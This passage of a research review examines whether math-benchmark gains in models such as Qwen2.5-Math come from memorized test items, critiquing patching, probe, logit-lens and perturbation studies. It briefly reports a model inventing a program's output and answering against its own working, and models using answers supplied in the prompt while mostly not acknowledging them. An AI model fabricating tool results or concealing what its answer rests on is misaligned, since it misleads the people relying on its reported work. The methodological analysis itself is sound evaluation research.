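By definition, the original model got every leakage item wrong. But when Yan and colleagues tested it on leakage items in a later experiment, it solved 78% of those from MATH-500 and 50% of those from Minerva Math. They take the 78% as a sign that the model was already contaminated, but that doesn't explain why it had failed on these items before.

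Chance must be part of the explanation. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems on 70% of its attempts. It would get about 30 wrong in one run and solve about 21 of those in a second. If training raised the success rate to 95%, nearly all of the 30 would turn from wrong to right and count as leaked, even though the model could usually solve them before training. Many MATH-500 problems seem to be borderline in this way. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and found that answers of medium frequency were neither reliably right nor reliably wrong.

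The trained model's results also vary. It got every leakage item right when the team assigned the labels, but on retesting it solved 98% of those from MATH-500 and 88% of those from Minerva Math.

But chance alone probably doesn't explain a score as high as 78%. The problems a model fails once tend to be harder, so its score on a second try at them should normally be below its overall score, which was 72.2% in Wu and colleagues' best set-up. Leaving out the problems that the trained model also failed would raise the figure somewhat. A change of prompt could explain the rest. This model does much worse on MATH-500 with the chat template, so if the labels came from runs with the template and the later tests left it out, many "wrong" items would become easy.

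Whatever the cause, the MATH-500 leakage group consists mostly of problems that the original model can solve. Training that only made its output more consistent could raise its accuracy from 78% to 98%.

### Perplexity of the answer and of the full text

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of T tokens:

> perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × sum of log P(each answer token, given the question and the tokens before it) )

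If the answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. At a probability of 0.5, it is 2.

Yan and colleagues measured perplexity after 0, 50, 100 and 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text. They call this the "perplexity paradox" and take it as a sign that the model is learning a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, which weakens its understanding of the question. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of Qwen's answers stayed high.

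The rise for the full text also appears in the two comparison models, so it isn't specific to memory. This kind of training rewards only what the model writes, so the model could easily get worse at predicting the questions.

The fall in answer perplexity may follow from the model's accuracy. A model that becomes more confident gives a higher probability to whatever answer it already favors, which on MATH-500 is usually the correct one. On LiveMathBench, even the trained model solves only 21% of the problems, so extra confidence would mostly make wrong answers more probable. Qwen can also answer some problems immediately without having stored the answer, as Lan and colleagues found with renumbered MATH problems. Measuring answer perplexity on renumbered MATH-500 problems would show whether the fall depends on the original answers.

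### Patching and weight replacement

To locate the effect, the team used activation patching between the two models. They copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original then answered correctly. Copying the output of a layer's MLP worked better than copying the output of its attention heads. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and researchers often regard it as the place where a model stores facts.)

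Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, so this result doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues chose those layers because they come just before the drop and because another measure begins to climb there.

That other measure comes from replacing weights in the trained model's MLPs, each of which has three weight matrices. The team replaced the matrices one at a time, two with constant values and the third with random numbers, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. For two of the three matrices, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22, which the team interprets as where training changed the weights most. But the test measures how much the model relies on a matrix, not how much training changed it, so the original model might show the same peak.

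Training can also cause a drop like the one at layer 21 without any recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. For the same question, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity of 0.99 at the first layer (1 means the same direction) but only 0.49 at the last. If the models in the recall study diverged similarly, activations copied from a late layer would not fit the rest of the original network. Yan and colleagues explain the drop similarly, but they regard the mismatch as an adaptation to the retrieval signal.

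### The logit lens on one inequality

Yan and colleagues used the logit lens to see which tokens each layer favored on a MATH-500 problem they describe as an obvious case of leakage. The solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 has the form a < x < b, and the task is to find a + b. Dividing by 2 and adding 1 gives −1 < x < 5, so the answer is 4.

They sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. In the correct one, a signal appeared at layer 19 and faded at layers 21 and 22, and then the MLP at layer 23 pushed strongly towards "4". In the incorrect one, which ended in 3, the signal at layer 19 was weaker, but the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still pushed towards "4". The team concludes that these MLPs store the answer and that the middle layers determine whether the model outputs it.

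The two solutions printed in the paper suggest a simpler explanation, that the model made a calculation error and then accurately reported the result. In the correct solution, the model divides by 2, adds 1 to both bounds to get −1 and 5, and adds them. In the incorrect one, it writes code that adds 1 only to the lower bound, which gives −1 and 4, for a sum of 3.

The "4" in the failed attempt could also have come from the upper bound of −2 < x − 1 < 4, which the model had just written, or the later layers may have worked out the correct sum after the slip. Changing the 8 in the problem to 10 would help distinguish these possibilities from a stored answer, because the correct answer would become 5 but a stored answer should still push the model towards "4".

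### Probes that compare leakage and stable items

Linear probes distinguished leakage items from stable ones best at layer 20. The team also fitted a small network to the way activations change from layer to layer, treating the layers as moments in time, and found that the two groups moved apart fastest at layers 18 to 20.

These results agree, but both depend on how the items were labeled. Stable items are the ones the original model got right and leakage items are the ones it got wrong, so the groups should differ in difficulty even if neither contains a memorized problem.

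Difficulty is easy to read from activations. Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes to predict how hard people find AMC problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.84. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) did something similar with the problems in DeepMath-103K, and its probe correctly placed the GSM8K questions at the easier end. (The paper chose DeepMath because the dataset came out after Qwen2.5, to limit leakage, but most of the problems in it are older than the dataset.)

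A fairer comparison would match leakage and stable items by how often the original model solves them over many attempts. If the probe still separated the two groups, difficulty would be a much less likely explanation.

### Resetting layers to their old weights

The strongest evidence for the circuit comes from mixing the two models. Yan and colleagues put the original MLP weights back into selected layers of the trained model. They also did the reverse, keeping the trained weights only in selected layers and resetting everything else. The table shows accuracy on leakage items:

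| Version | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 18–20 keep trained weights | – | 42% |
| Only layers 21–22 keep trained weights | 80% | 32% |
| Only layers 18–22 keep trained weights | – | 46% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math. Accuracy on stable items hardly changed. Accuracy on the LiveMathBench leakage items stayed at 70% throughout.

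All the percentages in the table are even, which would fit groups of 50 problems. If so, the drop from 98% to 86% is a net loss of six problems. Six losses and no gains would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and Minerva Math shows a larger drop, so the effect is probably real.

It is less clear that layers 18 to 20 are special. Resetting them did more damage than resetting layers 21 and 22, but it also changed three layers instead of two. The loss per layer was 4 points on MATH-500 and 5.3 on Minerva Math for layers 18 to 20, compared with 3 and 5 for layers 21 and 22. Resetting three layers elsewhere, such as 10 to 12, would be a better comparison.

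The reverse experiment counts against a self-contained circuit. If layers 18 to 22 triggered and carried the retrieval, putting their trained weights into the original model should transfer at least some of the gain. With those weights, the model scored 46% on Minerva Math, slightly below its original 50%. Yan and colleagues accept that the shortcut is partly distributed over the network. They also filled layers 18 to 20 with random weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 34%, but random weights could disrupt any calculation that passes through those layers.

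The LiveMathBench control is also weaker than it looks. The trained model solves only 21 of the 100 problems in the later audit, so the control's leakage group is probably small. In a group of ten, a steady 70% would mean the model still solved seven problems. More importantly, an appendix reports that the LiveMathBench *stable* items were more sensitive to the resets than the leakage items. The team attributes this to differences between the two sets of questions. But the stable items are new problems that the model solves both before and after training, so the affected layers must also contribute to ordinary problem solving.

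### Llama, OLMo and other Qwen models

Patching recovered almost nothing in Llama and OLMo, and the logit lens showed the answer only in their last few layers. The team takes this to confirm that the circuit depends on contaminated knowledge. But spurious rewards barely improved these two models, so there was little gain for patching to recover. The Llama models that did improve in Chen and colleagues' experiments would make a better control. If they showed Qwen's pattern on problems they had never seen, the pattern would not be due to recall.

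The results for Qwen3-8B were mixed. Spurious rewards raised its scores, it could complete truncated problems, and its logit-lens curves resembled those of Qwen2.5-Math. The weight-replacement measure also peaked, but at layer 33 of 36, much nearer the end of the network. In the patching test, its results resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B is less contaminated. That may be right, but the patching result, which bears most directly on cause, was still not reproduced in the next generation of Qwen.

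The effect did carry over to a smaller model of the same generation, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where the team found 38 leakage items in MATH-500. Resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on them from 39.5% to 2.6%, or from 15 problems to one. This drop is the best sign that these layers matter in more than one model. Copying MLP outputs again worked better than copying attention outputs. However, the starting accuracy of 39.5% shows how unstable the labels are, because the trained model had supposedly got all 38 right. Yan and colleagues present the result as evidence about the Qwen2.5 family only.

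### Scaling selected neurons

The team then tried to control the effect without changing any weights. In each layer they picked ten neurons using this score:

> score = activation strength × (1 + λ × share of the answer's tokens among the neuron's top ten)

The "top ten" are the tokens that the neuron's output most favors, and λ sets how much this matters. The study then multiplied the chosen neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. At layer 18, weakening these neurons lowered accuracy on leakage items by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. On clean problems, the changes in accuracy followed no pattern.

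Because the score uses the correct answer, it could select neurons that simply favor the answer's token. Neurons that favor "4" should help whenever the answer is 4, whether the model remembered it or worked it out. The same selection did not help on the clean problems, which is a partial check on this.

The effect is also small compared with the variation between layers. In a table covering all 28 layers, accuracies range from about 32% to 58% and differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which would be consistent with a test set of 40 problems. One of the highest accuracies, 57.5%, comes from layer 12, well away from the proposed circuit.

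One example does look like recall. The task is to find the infinite sum of F(n+1) ÷ (F(n) × F(n+2)), where F(n) is the nth Fibonacci number. Each term equals 1/F(n) − 1/F(n+2), so nearly everything cancels and the sum is 2. With the neurons strengthened, the model wrote a program to add up the terms and made up the program's output, a list of partial sums that rises to 2.519. It then gave 2 as their limit. The answer contradicts the working, so it must have come from elsewhere, and memory is a likely source. A systematic count of such contradictions would be better evidence than the change in accuracy.

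### The gated audit

Weakening the neurons on every question would also disturb answers that don't rely on memory, so Yan and colleagues added a gate. A probe at layer 19 scores each question, and they intervene only if the score is higher than that of 99% of a set of control questions. The intervention halves the activations of 50 neurons in that layer. If the model no longer gives a correct answer it gave before, the team counts that answer as dependent on the shortcut.

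| Questions | Gate fired | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 leakage items | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH, easy problems in English | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| Omni-MATH sample | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The intervention made 19 correct answers in the MATH-500 group wrong. The other 60 stayed correct even though the gate had flagged them. The probability of 19 losses and no gains by chance is about four in a million. But the group started with only correct answers, so any disturbance could only lower its score, and many of the items are borderline enough that a small disturbance might make the answer wrong. The result needs to be compared with the effect of halving 50 random neurons on the same questions.

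The gate never fired on AIME 2025, LiveMathBench or OlymMATH, so the intervention never took place there and the unchanged scores don't show what it does. Leakage items are harder for the original model than stable ones, so a probe that measured only difficulty should have fired often on these much harder tests. The gate therefore doesn't just measure difficulty, and it doesn't respond to competition mathematics in general either.

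The gate may still be detecting MATH-500 as a dataset. MATH-500 problems come from one collection, with a recognizable style and typesetting, and are easier than those in the other four sets. The gate could have learned this contrast directly, depending on which control questions the team used to set the threshold. The Omni-MATH result adds to the doubt, because the gate fired on only three problems even though most had a match in the DeepMath pool and Qwen could well have been exposed to many of them. This is only a hint, since some of those matches may be false and exposure doesn't guarantee memory.

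Three further groups of problems would properly test what the gate detects: MATH-500 items that the model always gets right, MATH-500 items with new numbers, and newly written problems in the style of MATH. If the gate detects stored answers, it should fire less on the renumbered items and hardly at all on the new ones, whereas if it detects the dataset, it should fire on all three groups.

### A single direction for reasoning and memory

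The idea that a model switches between two modes also appears in earlier work. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. They recorded activations at the last token of each question and computed, for each layer:

> direction = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on memory questions

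Reasoning and memory questions fell on opposite sides along this direction. Adding the direction to the activations usually improved performance on reasoning questions, and subtracting it usually helped on memory questions. Gemma 2 gained the most, rising from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

The labels describe the questions and don't indicate whether any model had seen them. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it needs, and Hong and colleagues split the set at 0.5. They labeled other datasets as a whole. GSM8K and its multilingual version count as reasoning, while PopQA (questions about facts) and the humanities part of a Chinese exam set count as memory.

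The doubt about labels therefore applies even more strongly here. A GSM8K problem counts as reasoning even if the model has memorized its solution. The direction may indicate whether a question calls for a calculation or a fact, rather than whether the model has stored the solution. Nabi makes a similar distinction and avoids calling factual recall "memorization".

Hong and colleagues argue that the direction doesn't reflect surface wording, because the same direction works across subjects, languages and question formats. The split within MMLU-Pro supports this best, since all those questions have the same format. But questions that need calculation also tend to contain numbers and units, whatever the subject.

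Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B to test how well surface features distinguish groups of questions. Question length alone separated MATH-500 from PopQA with about 96.5% accuracy. Nabi then added two more datasets and matched the groups by length, giving 400 questions. A single direction in the activations classified 99.75% of them correctly, but a simple classifier based only on which words occurred reached 96%. After reinforcement learning, a newly fitted direction separated the groups as well as before, but its average cosine similarity with the old direction was only 0.45. A direction found in an original model may therefore be a poor guide to the trained one.

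One of Hong and colleagues' experiments does bear on stored solutions. Some GSM8K questions fell on the memory side, so the team suspected leakage. They compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. Pushing the models away from the reasoning side hurt performance on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM8K, and a slight push even improved performance on GSM8K a little. This would be expected if the models partly remembered the original problems. But GSM-Symbolic might also be harder, so that any disturbance would hurt performance more there. Repeating the test on GSM1K, which is newer than some of the models, would help to separate the two explanations.

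## Correct answers that appear before the reasoning is written

Some models can give the right answer before their traces reach it. Researchers usually show this by stopping a model partway through a trace and making it answer at once. If the answer is correct and doesn't appear in the text so far, it must have come from inside the network. This is often called latent reasoning, meaning computation in the activations that doesn't appear in the text. But a memorized answer would also be available early, and Lan and colleagues use much the same method to detect contamination.

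### Truncated traces in eleven languages

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applies this method to three Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The easier problems come from MGSM, which has 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The harder ones come from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, in the same eleven languages.

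Each model wrote a full trace. The team then kept only part of it, closed the thinking section and added a short phrase asking for the final number. They varied the share of sentences kept, starting from 0%, in steps of 10% for MGSM and 5% for AIME, and sampled ten answers at each cut. The AIME steps are still coarse because English AIME traces averaged more than 230 sentences, so 5% of one is about as long as a whole MGSM trace.

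With no trace at all, a single attempt was right on about 20% of MGSM problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Accuracy rose as the models saw more of the trace, often before the answer had appeared in it. To exclude answers that a model could simply copy from the visible text, the team calculated a latent reasoning score:

> score = average over all cuts of [accuracy × (1 − share of correctly solved problems whose answer is already in the text)]

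If accuracy at one cut is 40% and the text already contains the answer in a quarter of those cases, that cut contributes 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. The table shows average accuracy over all cuts, followed by the score:

| Model and language | MGSM | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, English | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.10 / 0.03 |
| 32B, English | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.06 |
| 7B, Swahili | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 32B, Swahili | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.01 / 0.00 |

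Either explanation could account for the gap between languages. The models understand English better than Swahili, and they have probably also seen more copies of GSM8K problems in English.

The low AIME scores suggest that the models rarely recall an AIME answer directly, though they may still reproduce memorized solutions. The study pools the two exams, but only AIME 2024 could have been in the models' training data, so separate results would have been more informative.

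A model can produce early answers without being trained on reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no such training, scored 0.57 on MGSM in English. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model, scored only 0.11 despite higher accuracy, because it often writes the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then keeps writing.

### Easy questions and newly generated ones

Other studies also find early answers mainly on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final choice on multiple-choice questions from part of its trace. On MMLU, the probes were accurate from the start, well before a second model reading the trace could tell which option R1 would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, they started near chance and improved as the trace went on. The team attributes this difference to MMLU mostly requiring recall. Some of the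 clearest early answers are therefore to factual questions, which involve little calculation.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a correct solution and had the model Gemma-2-9B-IT continue from there. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. The corruptions on GSM8K were all numerical and those on BIG-Bench Hard were not, but numerical corruptions still led to errors in 64.5% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic. Jia and Mu attribute the GSM8K result to arithmetic shortcuts that bypass the written steps, which a memorized answer would also do.

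In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer after every sentence. Its answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. That average covers several tasks, including choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. The numerical questions come from the OpenAI paper that introduced MATH-500, so the model may have known some of them.

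The result is different for tasks that a program generates from scratch. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models work out whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Probes for the final answer did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when the probability they assigned to the right answer rose above 90%. Memory can't help with a random sequence, so the result fits the idea that early answers come from memory. But it could also arise because counting takes many steps in order, which a network can't easily do all at once.

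New problems that need only a few steps are a better test of whether a model needs recall to answer correctly without a trace. In Lan and colleagues' test, a Qwen2.5-Math model correctly answered nearly a quarter of the GSM1K questions, which were new to it, before writing any reasoning. Getting about 20% of MGSM right without a trace therefore doesn't require recall, though a model could still remember some answers and compute others.

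### What the layer readings add

The multilingual team also used the logit lens to track the correct answer across layers. At each layer, they ranked all possible next tokens and recorded the rank of the answer's first token. Within each model, this rank changed in much the same way in every language. In the larger models, the correct answer began to stand out in the middle layers.

They then compared each language's activations with those for the English version of the same problem. French, German, Chinese and other widely used languages were closer to English than Swahili or Telugu were. German was almost as close to English on problems the model got wrong as on those it got right, so the similarity doesn't come simply from reaching the same answer. The team infers that the models reason along a path centered on English. A model that had memorized the English problem and recognized its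 translation might show the same similarity. The first token is also limited evidence, since for an answer such as 160 it may be only the digit 1.

A probe that finds an answer early may be detecting something else. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, recorded Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it named a wrong candidate in a synthetic reasoning task. One probe identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to find the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With Qwen3-8B and MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to decode than the candidate. The model, the task or the probe could have caused this reversal, but the team could not determine which.

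The answer a probe reads partway through a trace may not be the one the model would give if stopped there. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for addition problems. When forced to answer, the models it studied usually became reliably correct only near the end of the trace. Forced answers are better evidence than probes of what a model would answer if stopped, but they can't show where the answer came from.

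### Changing a number or only the wording

To separate memory from latent reasoning, the multilingual team altered the MGSM problems that a model had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. They made two versions of each:

- *Number edit.* A program changed one number, usually by 1 or 2. Here the sign of recall is a repeat of the old answer.
- *Paraphrase.* Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the problem but kept every number. The answer stays the same, so a model that computes should still get it right. A model that depends on the original wording may fail.

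The models answered the new versions both without a trace and after writing a new one. These are the English results:

| Model | Repeats the old answer after a number edit (no trace / new trace) | Correct after a paraphrase (no trace / new trace) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31% / 25% | 70% / 100% |
| 14B | 27% / 16% | 86% / 100% |
| 32B | 32% / 20% | 81% / 99% |

In Swahili, the models repeated the old answer more often without a reasoning trace, in 37% to 52% of cases. The team concludes that the models rely on some memorization but mostly recompute their answers.

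The roughly 30% rate of repeated answers is weak evidence of memorization, because a question counts if any of ten attempts gives the old answer. If a model miscalculates and happens to land on the old number in 3.5% of attempts, the chance of at least one match in ten is 1 − 0.965¹⁰, or about 30%. Changing a number by 1 or 2 often leaves the new answer close to the old one, which makes accidental matches more likely. About 10% of the edits didn't change the answer at all.

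The other 70% is weak evidence that the models computed their answers, because the team didn't check whether they got the edited problems right. A model passes the test even if it gives neither the old answer nor the new one.

The paraphrase results have a similar weakness. The team selected problems that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts, so the model would fail some of them on a second round even with the original wording. The drop to between 70% and 86% may be partly due to chance. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found that models often fail an original question and then answer a paraphrase correctly, so failing a paraphrase isn't good evidence of memorization.

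Passing doesn't rule out exposure. Training on semantic duplicates can raise scores, as the Olmo 3 experiments showed. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that models that process images also did better on the original test questions after training on paraphrases of them. In one group of runs, their accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower on altered versions of the questions than on the originals.

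### An example the check gets wrong

Take an invented problem. A baker packs 12 boxes with 8 rolls each and then sells 30 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 12 × 8 − 30 = 66. If the 8 becomes a 9, the answer is 78. The table shows how the check would classify five ways of answering:

| What the model does | Answer after the number edit | Answer after the paraphrase | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
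| Works out the method and calculates | 78 | 66 | Computed |
| Recalls 66 from the exact wording | 66 | Wrong | Recalled |
| Recalls 66 from the meaning | 66 | 66 | Mixed |
| Recalls the method and puts in the new numbers | 78 | 66 | Computed |
| Recalls 66, but guesses when a number changes | 80 | 66 | Computed |

The last row is a plain mistake. The model recalled its original answer, and it passes only because nobody checks whether 80 is correct.

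In a subtler case, the model has memorized the method but still computes the answer. A researcher could wrongly conclude that it also derived the method.

Measuring accuracy on the edited problems corrects the mistake in the last row. *GeoLaux* (2025), a geometry benchmark, does this for 159 problems. Gemini 3 Pro changed the numbers in each problem, and people checked the changes. The models did about as well as they had on the original problems and almost never gave the old answers.

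An edit can reveal a remembered method only if it makes that method fail. In the bakery problem, if the baker sells only full boxes, a customer who needs 30 rolls has to buy four boxes. That leaves 64 rolls, but the old method still gives 66. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of edit to 279 of the hardest MATH problems. Its simple and hard edits both change the answer, but only the hard edits make the original method fail.

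One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting next to one another. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first two presenters must be neighbors, as must the last two, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12.

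The simple edits show that exposure can matter. They lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 45.1% to 35.4% on problems from the MATH training set, but its accuracy on problems from the test set rose slightly, from 24.4% to 26.1%. NuminaMath-7B-CoT, which was trained on Numina's corpus, showed the same pattern. If the edits had just made the problems harder, accuracy should have fallen on both sets.

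Hard edits lowered accuracy much more, from 94.3% to 78.5% for OpenAI's o1-mini and from 58.8% to 27.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. But the edited problems are also harder for a model that has not memorized the originals. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors by hand and attributed 40% to memorization, which included applying the original problem's method where it no longer worked.

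### Answers already in the prompt

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, tested how strongly models rely on an answer they can see. (This is a different team from the one that tested Qwen2.5 on truncated problems.) They used 158 Chinese questions, each a subtly altered version of a simple problem, and gave the models varying amounts of help. Only five of the ten models make their reasoning visible, so only those five took part in every condition. Their average scores were:

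| Help in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that contains the answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.9% |
| Reasoning without any sentence that gives away the answer | 46.5% |
| None | 28.6% |

The paper reports a 26.9-point drop from the visible answer to the masked reasoning, but that figure compares an average over ten models with an average over five. The drop is 31.6 points when both averages cover the same five models.

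The team concludes that models depend mainly on answers, but their results also show a large effect of reasoning. Masking the answer within the same reasoning lowers scores by 19 points, while providing reasoning without the answer raises them by 18 over the question alone.

When the answer and reasoning in the prompt conflicted, the answer usually had more influence. The models scored 56.6% when given a correct answer with misleading reasoning, and 41.4% when given a wrong answer with correct reasoning. The gap was 39 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 3 for one version of Grok 3 Mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.3% when the prompt gave the correct answer but described it as incorrect, more than twice the 23.4% it scored with no help.

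Across the ten models, only about 20% of responses acknowledged the supplied answer, so a model can use an answer and write a solution that doesn't mention it. A model might do the same with an answer memorized in training, but the experiment doesn't test this because it supplied the answer in the prompt. Copying an answer from the prompt and retrieving one from the model's weights may involve quite different processes.

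The condition without help is more relevant to training. One question is how many corners a square has after losing a side. The correct answer is four, but models may answer five, which is the answer to the puzzle in which someone cuts off a corner. Errors like this suggest that the models memorized the original puzzles. To confirm this, the team would need to count how often the wrong answers match the answers to the original puzzles.

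## Experiments in which the memorized items are known

Researchers can be certain which items a model has seen if they put those items into its training data themselves. They also know how often each item appeared, and can choose at random which ones to leave out, so that seen and unseen items are equally hard on average. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, by contrast, had to infer its "leakage" labels from the model's behavior.

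Planting a problem in the training data ensures that a model is exposed to it, but not that the model recalls it. Planting the problem with a wrong answer can also reveal recall. For example, if a model trained on 3012 + 2473 = 7143 answers 7143 instead of the correct sum, 5485, it can't have got there by adding correctly.

### Addition and relations with wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on two tasks of this kind. The first is adding two four-digit numbers. The training set had 40,000 sums, and the team gave random wrong answers to 2%, 5% or 10% of them in separate runs. Every digit of a wrong answer differs from the correct digit in that place, so even a partly correct addition can't produce it.

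The second task requires combining two facts. For example, if Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, then Helen is the crush of Adam's mentor. The training text states each fact separately and includes 6,400 questions that combine two facts, with answers that name the wrong person in 5% or 10% of them.

By the end of training, the models gave nearly all the planted wrong answers and also answered nearly all new items correctly. The addition model learned to add before it memorized the planted errors. By step 4,000 it gave the correct answer to almost every sum with a planted error, although it had never seen those correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to give the planted answers instead.

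The correct answers were still detectable in the activations. With 5% wrong answers, the logit lens at layer 2 of the addition model gave the correct first digit for about half of the memorized sums and the planted digit for about 10%. One layer later, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In the relations task, a probe at layer 5 found the correct person for more than 30% of the memorized questions, compared with 5% by chance.

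The addition result may reflect only part of the sum. Adding the two leading digits and ignoring any carry gives the right first digit about half the time, so layer 2 may contain only 3 + 2 = 5. But the model could still finish the sum when Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit, writing the remaining digits almost perfectly.

They then interfered with the activations to see what the memorized answers depended on:

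| Intervention | Memorized wrong answers | Correct answers to new items |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the intermediate person, such as Drew | Substantially less likely | Even less likely |
| Stop key attention heads from reading other tokens (relations task) | Moderate drop | Large drop |
| Restore MLP activations from before memorization (addition task) | Sharp drop | Little change |

To erase Drew, the team trained probes to identify the intermediate person and removed the directions those probes used. They repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. As a control, they erased a random direction.

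The third intervention shows that little had to change for the model to store a wrong answer. The model had memorized 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. On that sum, the activation of the most influential neuron had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general activation pattern across other sums stayed much the same.

A model doesn't need to identify Adam's mentor to repeat a stored name, yet erasing the mentor made the stored name less likely. Recall can therefore depend on the same intermediate values as computation. Finding the 16 from the earlier divisibility problem in a model's activations does not rule out recall, and showing that erasing the 16 damages the answer is only weak evidence against it.

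Replacing the value is still informative, for example changing the 16 in that problem to 24. Du and colleagues erased the intermediate person but did not replace Drew with another mentor.

The two-stage pattern also appeared in a network with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained from scratch on the addition task. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models can recover an arithmetic rule internally even when about 80% of the labels are wrong, but suppress it in their output. Early in training, those models often memorized wrong labels faster than correct ones, so models don't always learn the rule first.

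### Planted test problems and further training

Real contamination usually includes correct answers. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, planted contamination of this kind in four base models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They continued each model's pretraining on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. One version of this data included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test problems in its first 2 billion tokens, and the other included none.

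They then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' training problems, using either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning. The original models' training data may have included some test problems, but that applies equally to both versions.

The contaminated models' scores jumped soon after exposure, then fell until they were close to those of the uncontaminated models. Further training widened the gap again. The contaminated versions led by more than 2 points in every reported case except Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The same model had the largest lead, 4 points, after reinforcement learning.

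Supervised fine-tuning widened the gap only on the planted benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also produced a gap, though a smaller one, on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim infer that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general ability. The HumanEval gap is better evidence for this, because a model could use remembered GSM8K solutions on GSMPlus.

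They also subtracted the gap on GSMPlus from the gap on GSM8K. For example, a contaminated model that leads by 3 points on GSM8K and 1 on GSMPlus has a difference of 2. This difference grew with model size after fine-tuning but shrank after reinforcement learning, even becoming negative.

These effects are small. For a gap between two scores near 50%, the paper's formula gives a 95% interval of roughly ±3.8 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and about ±6 on MBPP's 500. These intervals are probably too wide in one respect, because the formula treats the two versions' scores as independent even though both versions answer the same questions. But the formula also leaves out variation between training runs. The consistent direction of the gaps across models is more convincing than any single gap, and the contrast between the two training methods needs replication.

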